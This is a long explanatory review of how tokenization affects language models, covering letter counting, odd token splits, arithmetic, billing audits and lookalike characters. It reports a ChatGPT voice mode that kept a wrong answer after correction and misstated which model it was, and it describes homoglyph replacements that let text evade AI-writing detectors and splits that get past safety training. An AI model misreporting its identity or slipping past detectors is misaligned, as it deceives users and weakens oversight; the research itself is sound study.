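Tokens mattered more when GPT-4o had to find a letter's position. Its accuracy correlated most strongly with the length of the token containing the letter, at −0.245 for the first occurrence and −0.259 for the last. Long tokens seem to interfere more with locating a letter than with detecting it.

Tokenization may matter for counting even if accuracy barely correlates with the number of tokens in a word. All seven models read tokens, so comparing words with few tokens to words with many can't show how well the same models would count if they read letters. Splitting a word more finely may also have two opposite effects, because shorter tokens are easier to spell but leave more numbers to add. If these effects roughly cancelled, the correlation would be near zero.

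In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on six tasks, one of which was counting the characters in a string. Without thinking mode, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With thinking mode, it fell from 100% to 75%. Gemma4-31B, for example, counted 11 letters in the 10-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into unde + cl + ared.

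Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. CharBench tests how often one letter occurs in a word, and most of the word's tokens don't contain that letter. SyntaxBench tests the length of the whole word. Every token adds to that length, so being off by one letter on any token can make the answer wrong. Words with more tokens therefore give a model more chances to get the length wrong.

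But accumulating errors explain only part of the fall. If a model got the length of each token right 97.7% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it should still get a six-token word right about 87% of the time (0.977^6), far more often than 46.2%. The tokens in a long word must be harder than the average one-token word, or the model must also make mistakes when adding their lengths. Both are plausible. One-token words tend to be short and common, such as "getter" and "terminal", while SyntaxBench's longer words include "osphresiology". The 97.7% figure also comes from only 44 answers, 43 of them right.

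Longer words generally have more tokens, so it's unclear how much of the fall from 97.7% to 46.2% is due to the number of tokens and how much to word length. CharBench found that accuracy declines with length too, and its strings are at most ten characters long.

Larni and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by generating a random string of letters as long as each English word, so length can't explain an overall difference between the two sets. The random strings needed many more tokens, with 1.89 characters per token against 3.17 for English, yet they were usually no harder and sometimes easier. Across all tasks, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the random strings had the higher accuracy in 23 of those. This counts strongly against the idea that more tokens simply mean more errors. It fits better with the byte-level results, where the difficulty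 came from letters hidden inside long tokens.

The control doesn't work once the strings are grouped by number of tokens. Larni and colleagues also report that models did better on random strings than on English words in every group with the same token count. At the average rates above, though, six tokens hold about 19 characters of English but only about 11 of a random string, so these groups compare long words with much shorter strings. The random strings also differ from words in other respects, such as familiarity. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, did better on the English words, at 75.5% against 64% with four worked examples.

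The two benchmarks are therefore compatible. Longer words are harder in both, and neither shows that the number of tokens matters when everything else is equal. Settling that would require splitting the same word into different numbers of tokens.

### Reporting the count

A model may also contain information about the right count and still give a wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) that this is the main problem. They tested open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 unfinished sentences about how many times a letter occurs in a word, and took the most probable next token as the answer. The models did about as well as guessing, which would be right 33% of the time because the right answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3. Base versions of Gemma and Qwen nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread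 almost evenly.

The researchers then used probes to look for the count inside the models. They trained a separate probe for each letter and tested it on words outside its training set. Applied to the last token of the word, the probes gave the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words the model went on to miscount. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the accuracy of the probes on Qwen2.5-3B consistently stayed below 80%, so some of the information had apparently not reached that position.

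To see how the answer develops from layer to layer, they used a method called the logit lens. Normally a model applies its output table only to the state that leaves the last layer, which gives a score (a logit) for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same table to the state at an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. Datta and colleagues used it to follow the gap

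Δ_p = P(answer given) − P(correct answer)

through the network. The gap grew in the last layers. On average, the final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in LLaMA3.2-3B, and the researchers describe this as active suppression of the right count.

"Suppression" is a strong word for that result. The gap was measured only on questions the model got wrong, so it had to be positive by the end. A late rise could mean that the final layers override a right answer that was ahead, or that the model had no preference until then and settled on a wrong one. The logit lens shows where the change happens, but a growing gap alone doesn't show which of the two occurred.

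Activation patching is better suited to questions of cause. The researchers run the model on a "clean" prompt, such as one about the a's in "apple", and save its internal states. They then run it on a "corrupted" prompt about the a's in "ada", and replace one internal state with the saved one. If Δ is the amount by which the score for the clean prompt's right answer exceeds the scores of its main rivals, the effect of the replacement is

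restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

A value of 1 means this single state restores the model's behaviour on the clean prompt. A value of 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it pushes the model away from the right answer.

Datta and colleagues found no single component that carries the count from the word to the answer. The information seems to travel in small amounts through many attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. One head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of around 10–15%. This is modest causal evidence for suppression, and the researchers describe patching as less precise than the logit lens for this purpose.

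Acharya and colleagues give a reason to distrust the high probe scores as well. Longer words tend to contain more copies of any given letter, so a probe can partly guess the count from information about the word's length. Datta and colleagues kept their training and test words separate, which prevents memorization but doesn't remove this shortcut. They also ran no control tasks.

In experiments by Acharya and colleagues, probes for an ordinary letter-counting task beat predictions from simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains, in only 2 of 16 models. They then rebuilt the task so that word length, the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter revealed almost nothing about the answer. On this version the probes beat the simple predictions in 14 of the 16, so the models evidently contain some information about the count itself. On the rebuilt tasks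 the probes were right about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the models themselves, in small and large models alike.

That gap is much smaller than the one between 80% and 33%, and even it may overstate the probe's advantage, because the probe is trained on hundreds of labelled examples while the model is given three. Failures of reporting probably account for some of the errors in these models, but the case that they account for most of them is weak.

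### When every item is one token

Another way to isolate counting is to have the model count words that the tokenizer leaves whole. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats it ten times. The list was exactly ten tokens long in every model, so the models didn't have to recover any spelling. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Only the two larger Qwen models answered correctly.

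Venkatesh locates the error in an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately, about 85–93% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens gives 10 as the leading number before the MLP and 14 after it. Replacing the spaces in the list with commas fixes the answer in that model and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though the words are the same.

The evidence for Llama-3.2-1B is less convincing. The leading number before the block is 12, which is also wrong, and the block changes it to 8. When Venkatesh disabled the block, the model still answered 8. In the 3B model, replacing the block's output with an average moved the answers closer to the correct counts, but the answer for ten words was then 11.

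Venkatesh's probes recovered the count almost perfectly from the models that got it wrong. But each extra word makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the same result from the position of the last token, which is not necessarily a count the model could have reported. The experiment also used very few prompts. Even so, the wrong answers show that small models can miscount without subword splits.

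Larger models make similar mistakes. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B counted lists of ten items correctly every time but lists of eleven only 5% of the time, because it tended to give an even number when the answer was odd. All seven models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate with random strings than with common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens. The strings may have been easier to tell apart, but the extra tokens didn't make the lists harder to count.

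Models from 2026 still have limits on counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than a hundred model variants to count repeated symbols, such as a row of a's separated by commas. Each one counted reliably up to some limit and then failed abruptly, often answering with a round number like 500. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items. The internal signal that tracked its count broke down at the same point, so the model failed to keep count, not just to report it.

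"Strawberry" has three r's, far below a counting limit of 27. If a model like Gemma 3 27B can count two dozen symbols but miscounts the r's, a limit of this kind can't be the reason.

### How much of the "strawberry" failure comes from tokenization?

Tokenization best explains why counting letters is hard for a language model at all. In *Byte Language Models*, the subword models could handle letters in random strings but lost much of that ability with ordinary words, whereas the byte-level models did well on both. A model that receives "berry" as one number has to recall that the word has two r's, while a person or a byte-level model can find them in the input.

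Tokenization explains much less well why a model gives a particular wrong answer, or why the model sticks to that answer. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode says "seventeen" has three e's. It spells the word aloud correctly, with all four e's, then repeats that there are three, even though the spelling is now in the conversation. An earlier "three" may make another "three" more likely. The ChatGPT user who spelled out "strawberry" in 2024 got the same result.

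Removing the tokenizer would not guarantee right answers in small models either. Those that Datta and colleagues tested often defaulted to a habitual answer, and three of the five that Venkatesh tested miscounted whole tokens. Larger models count better, so missing spelling information probably explains a larger share of their errors on short words. No experiment described here compares letter counting in the same model trained with and without subword tokens, so any estimate of that share would be a guess. But I expect tokenization to be the largest single cause of miscounts when a capable model has to answer without writing anything out first.

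### Written steps, code and the models of 2026

Step-by-step reasoning helps because the model can first spell the word, which most models do fairly well, and then count a short list of letters. Once it has written s, t, r, a, w and so on separately, each letter is in its input, and it no longer has to recall how many r's are in "berry".

A reasoning trace in *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) shows that numbering the letters in a word can help a model count them, but that it can still miscount when it skips this step. Asked about the misspelling "strawberrry", which has an extra r, the model numbers the letters from 1 to 11 and correctly finds four r's. It then spells "strawberry" correctly but doesn't number the letters, and gives the familiar wrong answer of two r's.

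SyntaxBench's pooled scores for long words were 46.2% without thinking and 75% with it, but some models ran in only one mode, so the difference overstates or understates the benefit of thinking by an unknown amount. Two models ran in both modes, with mixed results. With four worked examples, thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the length of English words from 96.5% to 100%, but left Gemma4-31B's at 94.5%. On recognizing palindromes, it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%. Dai and Fan likewise found that reasoning versions of models used many more tokens to count long rows of symbols, but could count little or no further.

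Counting letters with code is more dependable. In *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports asking the model to check its answer with code, and it wrote a short program that calls Python's count function. The model only has to copy the word into the program. Python then counts the characters, so the model doesn't have to work out the spelling or the count itself. Models can easily copy an ordinary word but can fail to copy a glitch token.

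The word "strawberry" is now nearly useless as a test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), a paper on adding spelling information to embeddings, reports that the leading models of November 2025 answered the plain question correctly but still failed on slight variations. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question.

In April 2026 ChatGPT's official account announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry". When TechRadar's reporter tried GPT-5.5, it gave the right answer for "strawberry" but counted two r's in "cranberry", which has three (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s…’*, 2026). TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the fix. Training on many copies of a famous question could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

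These single examples show that such errors still reach users, but not how often. The systematic letter-counting scores above come from much weaker models than the best of late 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well the best models count. Even an open model in SyntaxBench, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the right length for all 400 strings, half English words and half random, when it used thinking and was given four examples.

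When a strong model has access to code, whether it counts letters correctly often depends on whether the product uses those capabilities. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode in the "seventeen" video was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, although it had told the user it was GPT-6. Landymore reports that the voice mode could have passed the question to a more powerful model but did not, even after the user had objected several times.

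## What happens when the same text is split in a different way?

The counting experiments above compared different words, so word length and familiarity varied along with the tokens. A cleaner test runs the same model on the same text and changes only how the text is split.

### How many splits a text has

Take " cat", with the space that usually comes before it. There are three gaps between its four characters, and each gap either has a token boundary or doesn't, so there are at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to split it, from the single token " cat" to four single characters. A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps, so the number of splits is at most

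2^(n−1)

Each extra character doubles this ceiling, which is 524,288 for 20 characters and more than 10^29 for 100. The true number is lower, because most long stretches of text aren't vocabulary entries. (Llama 2's tokenizer adds a space in front of "Tokens", which makes seven characters and a ceiling of 64. The word's 52 tokenizations come close to it.)

A program can count the splits without listing them. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, use a diagram in which every token is an arrow from the position where it starts to the position where it ends. Each path through the diagram is one tokenization. If N(i) is the number of ways to finish the string from position *i*, then N is 1 at the end of the string, and everywhere else

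N(i) = sum of N(j) over all tokens that run from i to j

For "low" in the toy vocabulary, only "w" fits at position 2, so N(2) = 1. Only "o" fits at position 1, because "ow" is not an entry, so N(1) = 1. At position 0, the tokens "l", "lo" and "low" lead to positions 1, 2 and 3, so N(0) = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A program can also use these counts to draw a split at random, with every split equally likely, which is how Ghosh and Jyothi produce their test inputs.

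### Most instruction-tuned models cope, at least in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text in two unusual ways. In the random splits, a program repeatedly broke the canonical tokens into smaller valid ones. In the character-level splits, every character became a separate token. The table shows the share of its usual score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

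| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These shares are surprisingly high for models trained on canonical splits. Models that did better on ordinary input also kept more of their performance, and finer splits generally did more damage.

The percentages somewhat overstate how much performance the models keep, though, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and a model gets some answers right by guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when the input was split into characters. That counts as keeping 43% of its performance, but most of the questions have four options, so guessing alone would score about 25%.

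Base models fail much more visibly. Zheng and colleagues gave base versions of OLMo2 and Llama-3.1 everyday requests split into characters, then measured what share of the words in the output were among the 10,000 most common English words. The highest share was 0.317. Asked for a recipe to serve to guests, one model wrote about "haviin gauests at your hoome". It had evidently picked up the topic but couldn't write normal English.

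Most of the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning. To find out why, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a spelling score of 0.786. The score was 0.07 when they removed the template that separates the request from the response. It was 0.181 when they kept the template but replaced the requests with the opening words of the responses, so that the model was again just continuing a text. The improvement apparently depends on both a marked boundary and training on responses that aren't continuations.

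Their explanation is that both kinds of model recognize the words but mistake the odd split for a misspelling. A base model continues in the same misspelled style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in good English whatever the request looks like. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. In the first, the base model correctly repeated an oddly split word 90.8% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model did so 92.0% of the time. In the second, the models had to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word with an odd split. They scored 48.2% and 55.8%, about the same as guessing. The first result is good evidence that the base model can read such words. The second is weaker evidence that the models mistake odd splits for misspellings, since models that were bad at spotting misspellings would also score about 50%.

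### Splits that help

An unusual split improves the answers on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks they chose for this purpose. They split the input into characters for three of the tasks and regrouped the digits for the fourth, arithmetic.

| Task | Usual split | Alternative split |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials form a given acronym | 49.7% | 57.4% |
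| Choose the right description of a piece of code | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | 36.5% | 70.2% |

The first row is relevant to the "strawberry" question. Every word in that test was a single token of 5 to 10 characters, so the usual split gave the model no separate letters. Showing the letters separately removed about a fifth of the errors. Tokenization therefore caused some of the miscounts, but the model still got more than a quarter of the words wrong when it was shown every letter. The true effect could be larger, since the model was not trained on text split this way.

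Separating the letters doesn't help with every spelling task either. On CUTE, the set of character tasks on which byte-level models did well, splitting the prompts into characters lowered the same Llama model's score by 15.3 points.

### Other languages

Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment on six tasks in 27 languages. With random splits, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.8% of its usual score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively. Llama's loss on random splits is about twice what Zheng and colleagues found in English. The languages account for only part of that gap, because the two studies also used different benchmarks and generated their random splits differently.

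Ghosh and Jyothi found that Qwen's accuracy in English stayed close to normal however finely they split the text, while its accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell further. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer normally cuts into more pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi link robustness to how well the training data represent a language, but Dutch is not rare on the web, so the amount of text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also say their analysis doesn't isolate the causes.

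A finer split also makes the input longer, which might be enough to hurt a model's performance. To test this, they repeated one task using only splits within 5% of the canonical length, and most of the loss remained. The position of the boundaries matters, as well as their number.

The main analysis leaves out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost into single characters, leaving few other splits to test. The average losses therefore don't cover some of the languages that tokenizers handle worst. The ranking of languages also depends on the task. When the researchers used the models' internal states to match sentences with their translations, the well-resourced European languages had the largest losses, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally more robust.

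People typing into a chat window don't normally produce these inputs, but unusual splits also occur in practice. A developer who prunes or replaces a tokenizer after training changes how ordinary text is split. Attackers can choose splits that get past safety training, which a later section covers. The most common cause is where a prompt ends.

### When a prompt stops in the middle of a token

A model that continues text directly, as in code completion, has to start its first new token where the prompt stops. If the prompt ends partway through what would normally be one token, the natural continuation becomes very unlikely. This is called the prompt-boundary problem or the partial token problem.

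*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* gives an example with the open model OLMo2-1B. The tokenizer splits the prompt "Hello wor" into "Hello" and " wor". A person would expect "ld" next, but the model gives that token a probability of only about 0.0005. If the prompt is just "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of 0.03, which is 60 times as high, although the shorter prompt contains less information.

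The tokenizer always turns " world" into a single token, so " wor" followed by "ld" never appeared in the training data. The model learned, correctly for that data, that the token " wor" does not begin the word "world". When it continues this prompt with the most probable token at each step, it writes "l" and then a comma.

A space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem. Most words have a token that includes the space before them, so a prompt that ends in a space already contains the first character of the next token. This is why developers often advise users not to end a prompt with a space.

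English speakers otherwise rarely notice the problem. Tokens in most vocabularies don't run past the end of a word, so a prompt that ends with a complete word also ends at a token boundary. In chat, control tokens separate the user's message from the reply, so the model never has to finish the user's last token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, looked at cases without these protections. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14–25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, which has long compounds, 3–38% do. In code, tokenizers often merge punctuation marks, such as a closing bracket and a colon. For six of the seven tokenizers tested, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation fall inside a token.

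They then asked models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code, and gave them the start of the repetition, cut off at one of these boundaries. The task is trivial because the answer is already in the prompt. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly.

| Method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ends inside a token | 15% | 16% | 5% |
| Prompt cut back to a token boundary | 94% | 89% | 88% |
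| Token healing | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test uses only prompts that trigger the problem, so the first row isn't an error rate for ordinary use. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and sometimes did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more thoroughly how its tokenizer splits text, so it gives the correct continuation a lower probability.

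This is consistent with the finding that stronger models cope better with unusual splits, because Zheng and colleagues tested whether models could read such splits, while this test requires them to write one. A model can recognize " wor" + "ld" as "world" in its input and still almost never produce that split.

### Token healing and byte-level probabilities

Token healing is a simple repair that removes the last token of the prompt and has the model continue from there, using only tokens that match the removed text. In the "Hello wor" example, it removes " wor" and requires the next token to begin with that text, so the model can now choose " world".

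Token healing sometimes fails because removing one token isn't always enough. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a tokenizer splits the prompt "yummy" into "yum" and "my". Token healing removes "my" and then allows only next tokens that begin with "my", which here are "my" and "myu". But the text might continue as "yummyum", which the tokenizer would split into "yum", "m" and "yum". Token healing can't produce this split because the token after the first "yum" is "m", which doesn't begin with "my".

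Phan and colleagues solve the problem exactly by adding up the probabilities of every valid token sequence that covers the prompt. They illustrate the problem with a language that uses only the letters A and B, and a vocabulary of three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B". Suppose half of all texts begin with A, and an A is followed by another A 70% of the time. The first token is "AA" if the text begins with AA, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and "A" if it begins with AB, which has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

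Now someone types the prompt "A". The tokenizer produces the token "A", which in the training data always came before a B. The model therefore gives a second A a probability of 0, when the right answer is 0.7. The token sequences that cover the typed text are "A" and "AA", and together they give the right result:

P(next letter is A) = P("AA") / [P("AA") + P("A")] = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15) = 0.7

The model had learned the right probabilities, but the forced boundary excluded the token to which it assigned most of the probability. The calculation requires no further training of the model. Phan and colleagues report an 18% improvement on benchmarks for filling in missing code, where the cursor is often in the middle of a token.

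With a real vocabulary, the difficulty is the number of possible token sequences. In one test, an early exact method would need about 2 × 10^30 tokens of computation for an average prompt, compared with 23.5 for ordinary use and 24.2 for ByteSampler, the method in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. ByteSampler excludes sequences that the tokenizer could never produce, which leaves just a few possibilities near the end of the prompt. Using such a method to generate a whole text byte by byte takes more computation, because the overhead recurs at every byte.

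### How the grouping of digits affects arithmetic

Correcting the end of the prompt does nothing for poor arithmetic, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. There the trouble is how the tokenizer groups digits throughout the numbers. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed this with additions such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 groups digits in threes from the left, and adding commas forces it to group them from the right:

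| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

In the first row, 830 and 352 are in units of ten thousand, but 118 is in units of a hundred thousand, so the tokens of the sum don't line up with the tokens of the numbers being added. They do line up in the second row. Grouping digits from the right raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

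Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well as commas, while separators that kept the left-hand grouping did not help. This suggests that commas helped by changing the grouping, and not for some other reason, such as people often writing large numbers with them. When the sum was longer than both of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 with left-hand grouping was right only 8.25% of the time. In nearly all of its wrong answers to these problems, it got the first three digits right and the fourth, the first digit of the second token, wrong. The arithmetic test by Zheng and colleagues also supports the grouping explanation, because they changed the grouping without adding any characters and accuracy still almost doubled.

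These are old models, but Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, found traces of the same effect in GPT-5. They asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which is when grouping from the left and from the right gives the same result. *TokEval* includes a measure that compares a tokenizer's boundaries with those produced by grouping from the right. For a six-digit number, grouping from the left puts its one boundary in the same place as grouping from the right. For a seven-digit number, it puts boundaries after the third and sixth digits, while grouping from the right puts them after the first and fourth, so none match.

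Tokenization also affects which mistakes a model makes. Bie and colleagues counted cases in which a model seemed to have shifted one number sideways before adding. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to use three-digit groups, most often shifted by three digits. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read single digits, most often shifted by one.

In this test, the models that split numbers into single digits tended to make more shifting errors overall, even though single digits always line up. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that single digits are worse, but it is evidence against treating them as a cure. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code made far fewer mistakes than any of the others. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the code tool or from miscopying the tool's output.

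Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, argue that the tokens a model writes matter more than those it reads. A model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once, whereas writing 5, 7 and 8 separately lets it deal with them one at a time and lets training correct each digit individually. To separate the effects of input and output tokens, they trained small models to add three-digit numbers with every combination of whole-number and single-digit tokens in the question and the answer. Models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably however they read the question, while those that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably.

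The advantage is more in learning than in what a model can eventually achieve. The best models that read whole numbers and wrote digits reached 98.6% accuracy, while the best that read digits and wrote whole numbers reached 98.9%. The experiment also reversed the digits so that the units came first, which makes carrying easier than in the usual order. Still, the experiment is a good reason to be careful when comparing models on arithmetic. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found 83 that compared models with different digit tokens without mentioning the difference.

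Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while OpenAI's open models and newer Llama models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), citing Singh and Strouse, describes a model whose tokenizer groups digits from the right. Its developers replaced their first pattern for doing this because it could take minutes on a document with a very long string of digits.

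Changing how a trained model splits numbers into tokens can make it less accurate. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a test in which a program made two small models write each digit in their working as a separate token. Granite 4.2 3B, which normally uses tokens of up to three digits, fell from 41 correct answers out of 60 to 22. Qwen 3.5 4B, which already uses single-digit tokens, did no worse. In nearly all the new errors where the researchers' built-in arithmetic circuit was active, the circuit had calculated the number correctly, but the model then went wrong while reading the result in unfamiliar tokens.

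### When a model writes more tokens than its text needs

The word "world" looks the same to a reader whether the model wrote it as one token or five, but five tokens take five steps of computation, and companies commonly charge by the token. Models normally write canonical tokens, even when their input is split oddly. But *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that further training can make a model use, on average, 2 to 2.5 times as many tokens as its text needs, with only a small loss of accuracy.

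A customer therefore can't verify a bill by reading the answer. Running the tokenizer on the text gives the canonical count, which is a reasonable estimate for a normal model but doesn't prove how many tokens the model produced. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a dishonest provider could exploit this uncertainty. Even when the customer could see all of the model's reasoning, the provider could overstate the count by 50.85%, turning an honest $100 charge into about $151, without alerting a statistical auditing method.

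A provider can overstate the token count by much more when the model's reasoning is hidden, because the customer has no text to count. The largest average overstatement that passed a different audit in that setting was 1,469%. These figures measure weaknesses in the audits and are not evidence that any company overcharges. Both audits rely on information from the provider, so Hoque and colleagues call for evidence outside the provider's control, such as a third party that reruns the request or secure hardware that certifies what the model computed.

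## How do lookalike and invisible characters change what a model reads?

Lookalike and invisible characters change the text itself, whereas the unusual splits described above leave every character in place. Readers don't notice the change, and the tokenizer splits the altered text by its normal rules. Anyone can paste such a character into a chat window, possibly without knowing it.

### What the screen shows and what the tokenizer receives

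A font turns each character's Unicode number, or code point, into a shape on the screen, and different numbers can have the same shape. The Latin "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic "а" is 1072, yet most fonts draw them alike. Such lookalikes are called homoglyphs. In UTF-8, the Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter takes two, and they share no bytes.

Some characters are invisible and take up no room on the screen. The zero-width space, for example, marks where a line may break, which is useful in scripts such as Thai that don't put spaces between words. UTF-8 still encodes it as three bytes.

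The tokenizer works with the numbers and has no access to the shapes. Suppose the toy vocabulary from the first section also had one token for the Cyrillic "о" and one for the zero-width space. Three versions of "lowest" would then look the same on the screen but produce different tokens:

| Change to "lowest" | Tokens |
|---|---|
| None | low, est |
| Cyrillic "о" instead of Latin "o" | l, о, w, est |
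| Zero-width space after the "o" | lo, zero-width space, w, est |

In the second row, the rule that joins l and o doesn't apply, because the Cyrillic letter is a different unit. In the third, l and o still merge, but the invisible character keeps "lo" from merging with "w". In both cases, the tokenizer doesn't produce the token "low", so the model can't use what it learned about that token and must process a sequence that was rare in its training data. If a real vocabulary has no entry for the new character, the tokenizer may split it into two or more byte tokens, or replace it with a single "unknown" token if it can't fall back on bytes.

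A character's embedding is not derived from its appearance, so a model can learn that the Cyrillic "о" resembles the Latin one only from training text that mixes or discusses the two, much as it has to learn the spelling of "berry" from text. It may therefore handle a common lookalike well and fail on a rare one that a person reads just as easily.

### Four kinds of imperceptible change

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), the source of the standard classification, describes four ways to change the stored text without changing what a reader sees.

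| Class | What differs from the displayed text | What the tokenizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | The text contains extra characters with no shape | Words broken into shorter pieces |
| Homoglyphs | Lookalikes replace ordinary characters | Rare or unknown tokens |
| Reorderings | Direction controls, meant for mixing scripts such as English and Arabic, make the display order differ from the stored order | Letters in the stored order, plus the controls |
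| Deletions | Control characters such as backspace hide other characters | The hidden characters as well as the visible ones |

Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial services on tasks such as translation and detecting toxic comments. One change to the text could make a vulnerable model significantly worse, and three made most models useless. Against IBM's toxicity classifier, three of the four classes of change reduced performance by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect. Boucher and colleagues think the classifier's tokenizer most likely discarded these characters, in which case the model received the same input as it would have from the original text.

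These results come from deliberate attacks, in which a program tried many changes to each text and kept the most damaging ones, so a stray character pasted by accident would usually do less harm. The systems tested are also older and smaller than current chat models.

The mismatch between displayed and stored text also affects search engines. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used uncommon encodings to manipulate results on Google and Bing. Many search systems compare the stored characters of a query with those of indexed documents, so an ordinary query can miss a page where the search term looks normal.

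### When a model misreads text that people read correctly

The best measurements of this effect come from tests of detectors for AI-written text. Many of these detectors are classifiers built on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on examples of human and machine writing. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) replaced two common vowels with Cyrillic lookalikes throughout machine-written texts. The RoBERTa detector then identified only 0.26% of them as machine-written.

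A more recent test found a smaller but still large effect. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) replaced different shares of the characters in texts that their RoBERTa detector had always caught.

| Characters replaced | Texts that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 41% |

At the 20% rate, the program replaced about 60 characters per text. Rewording the same kind of text reduced detection much less. The detector still caught 95% of the texts after another model had tried three times to make them sound more human, and 98% after they were translated through French and German and back. The detector therefore tolerated large changes in wording but not character replacements that look the same to a reader. This fits Creanga and Dinu's explanation that homoglyphs turn common tokens into rare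 ones, for which the detector has learned no useful statistics.

The 41% figure needs some caution because the detector was inaccurate even on unaltered text. At its default threshold, it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written. A stricter threshold removed those false alarms, but the detector then recognized only 1.2% of ordinary machine-written text. The paper also gives 30% as the homoglyph success rate at the default threshold in another comparison, without explaining the difference. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size depends on the detector and the setting.

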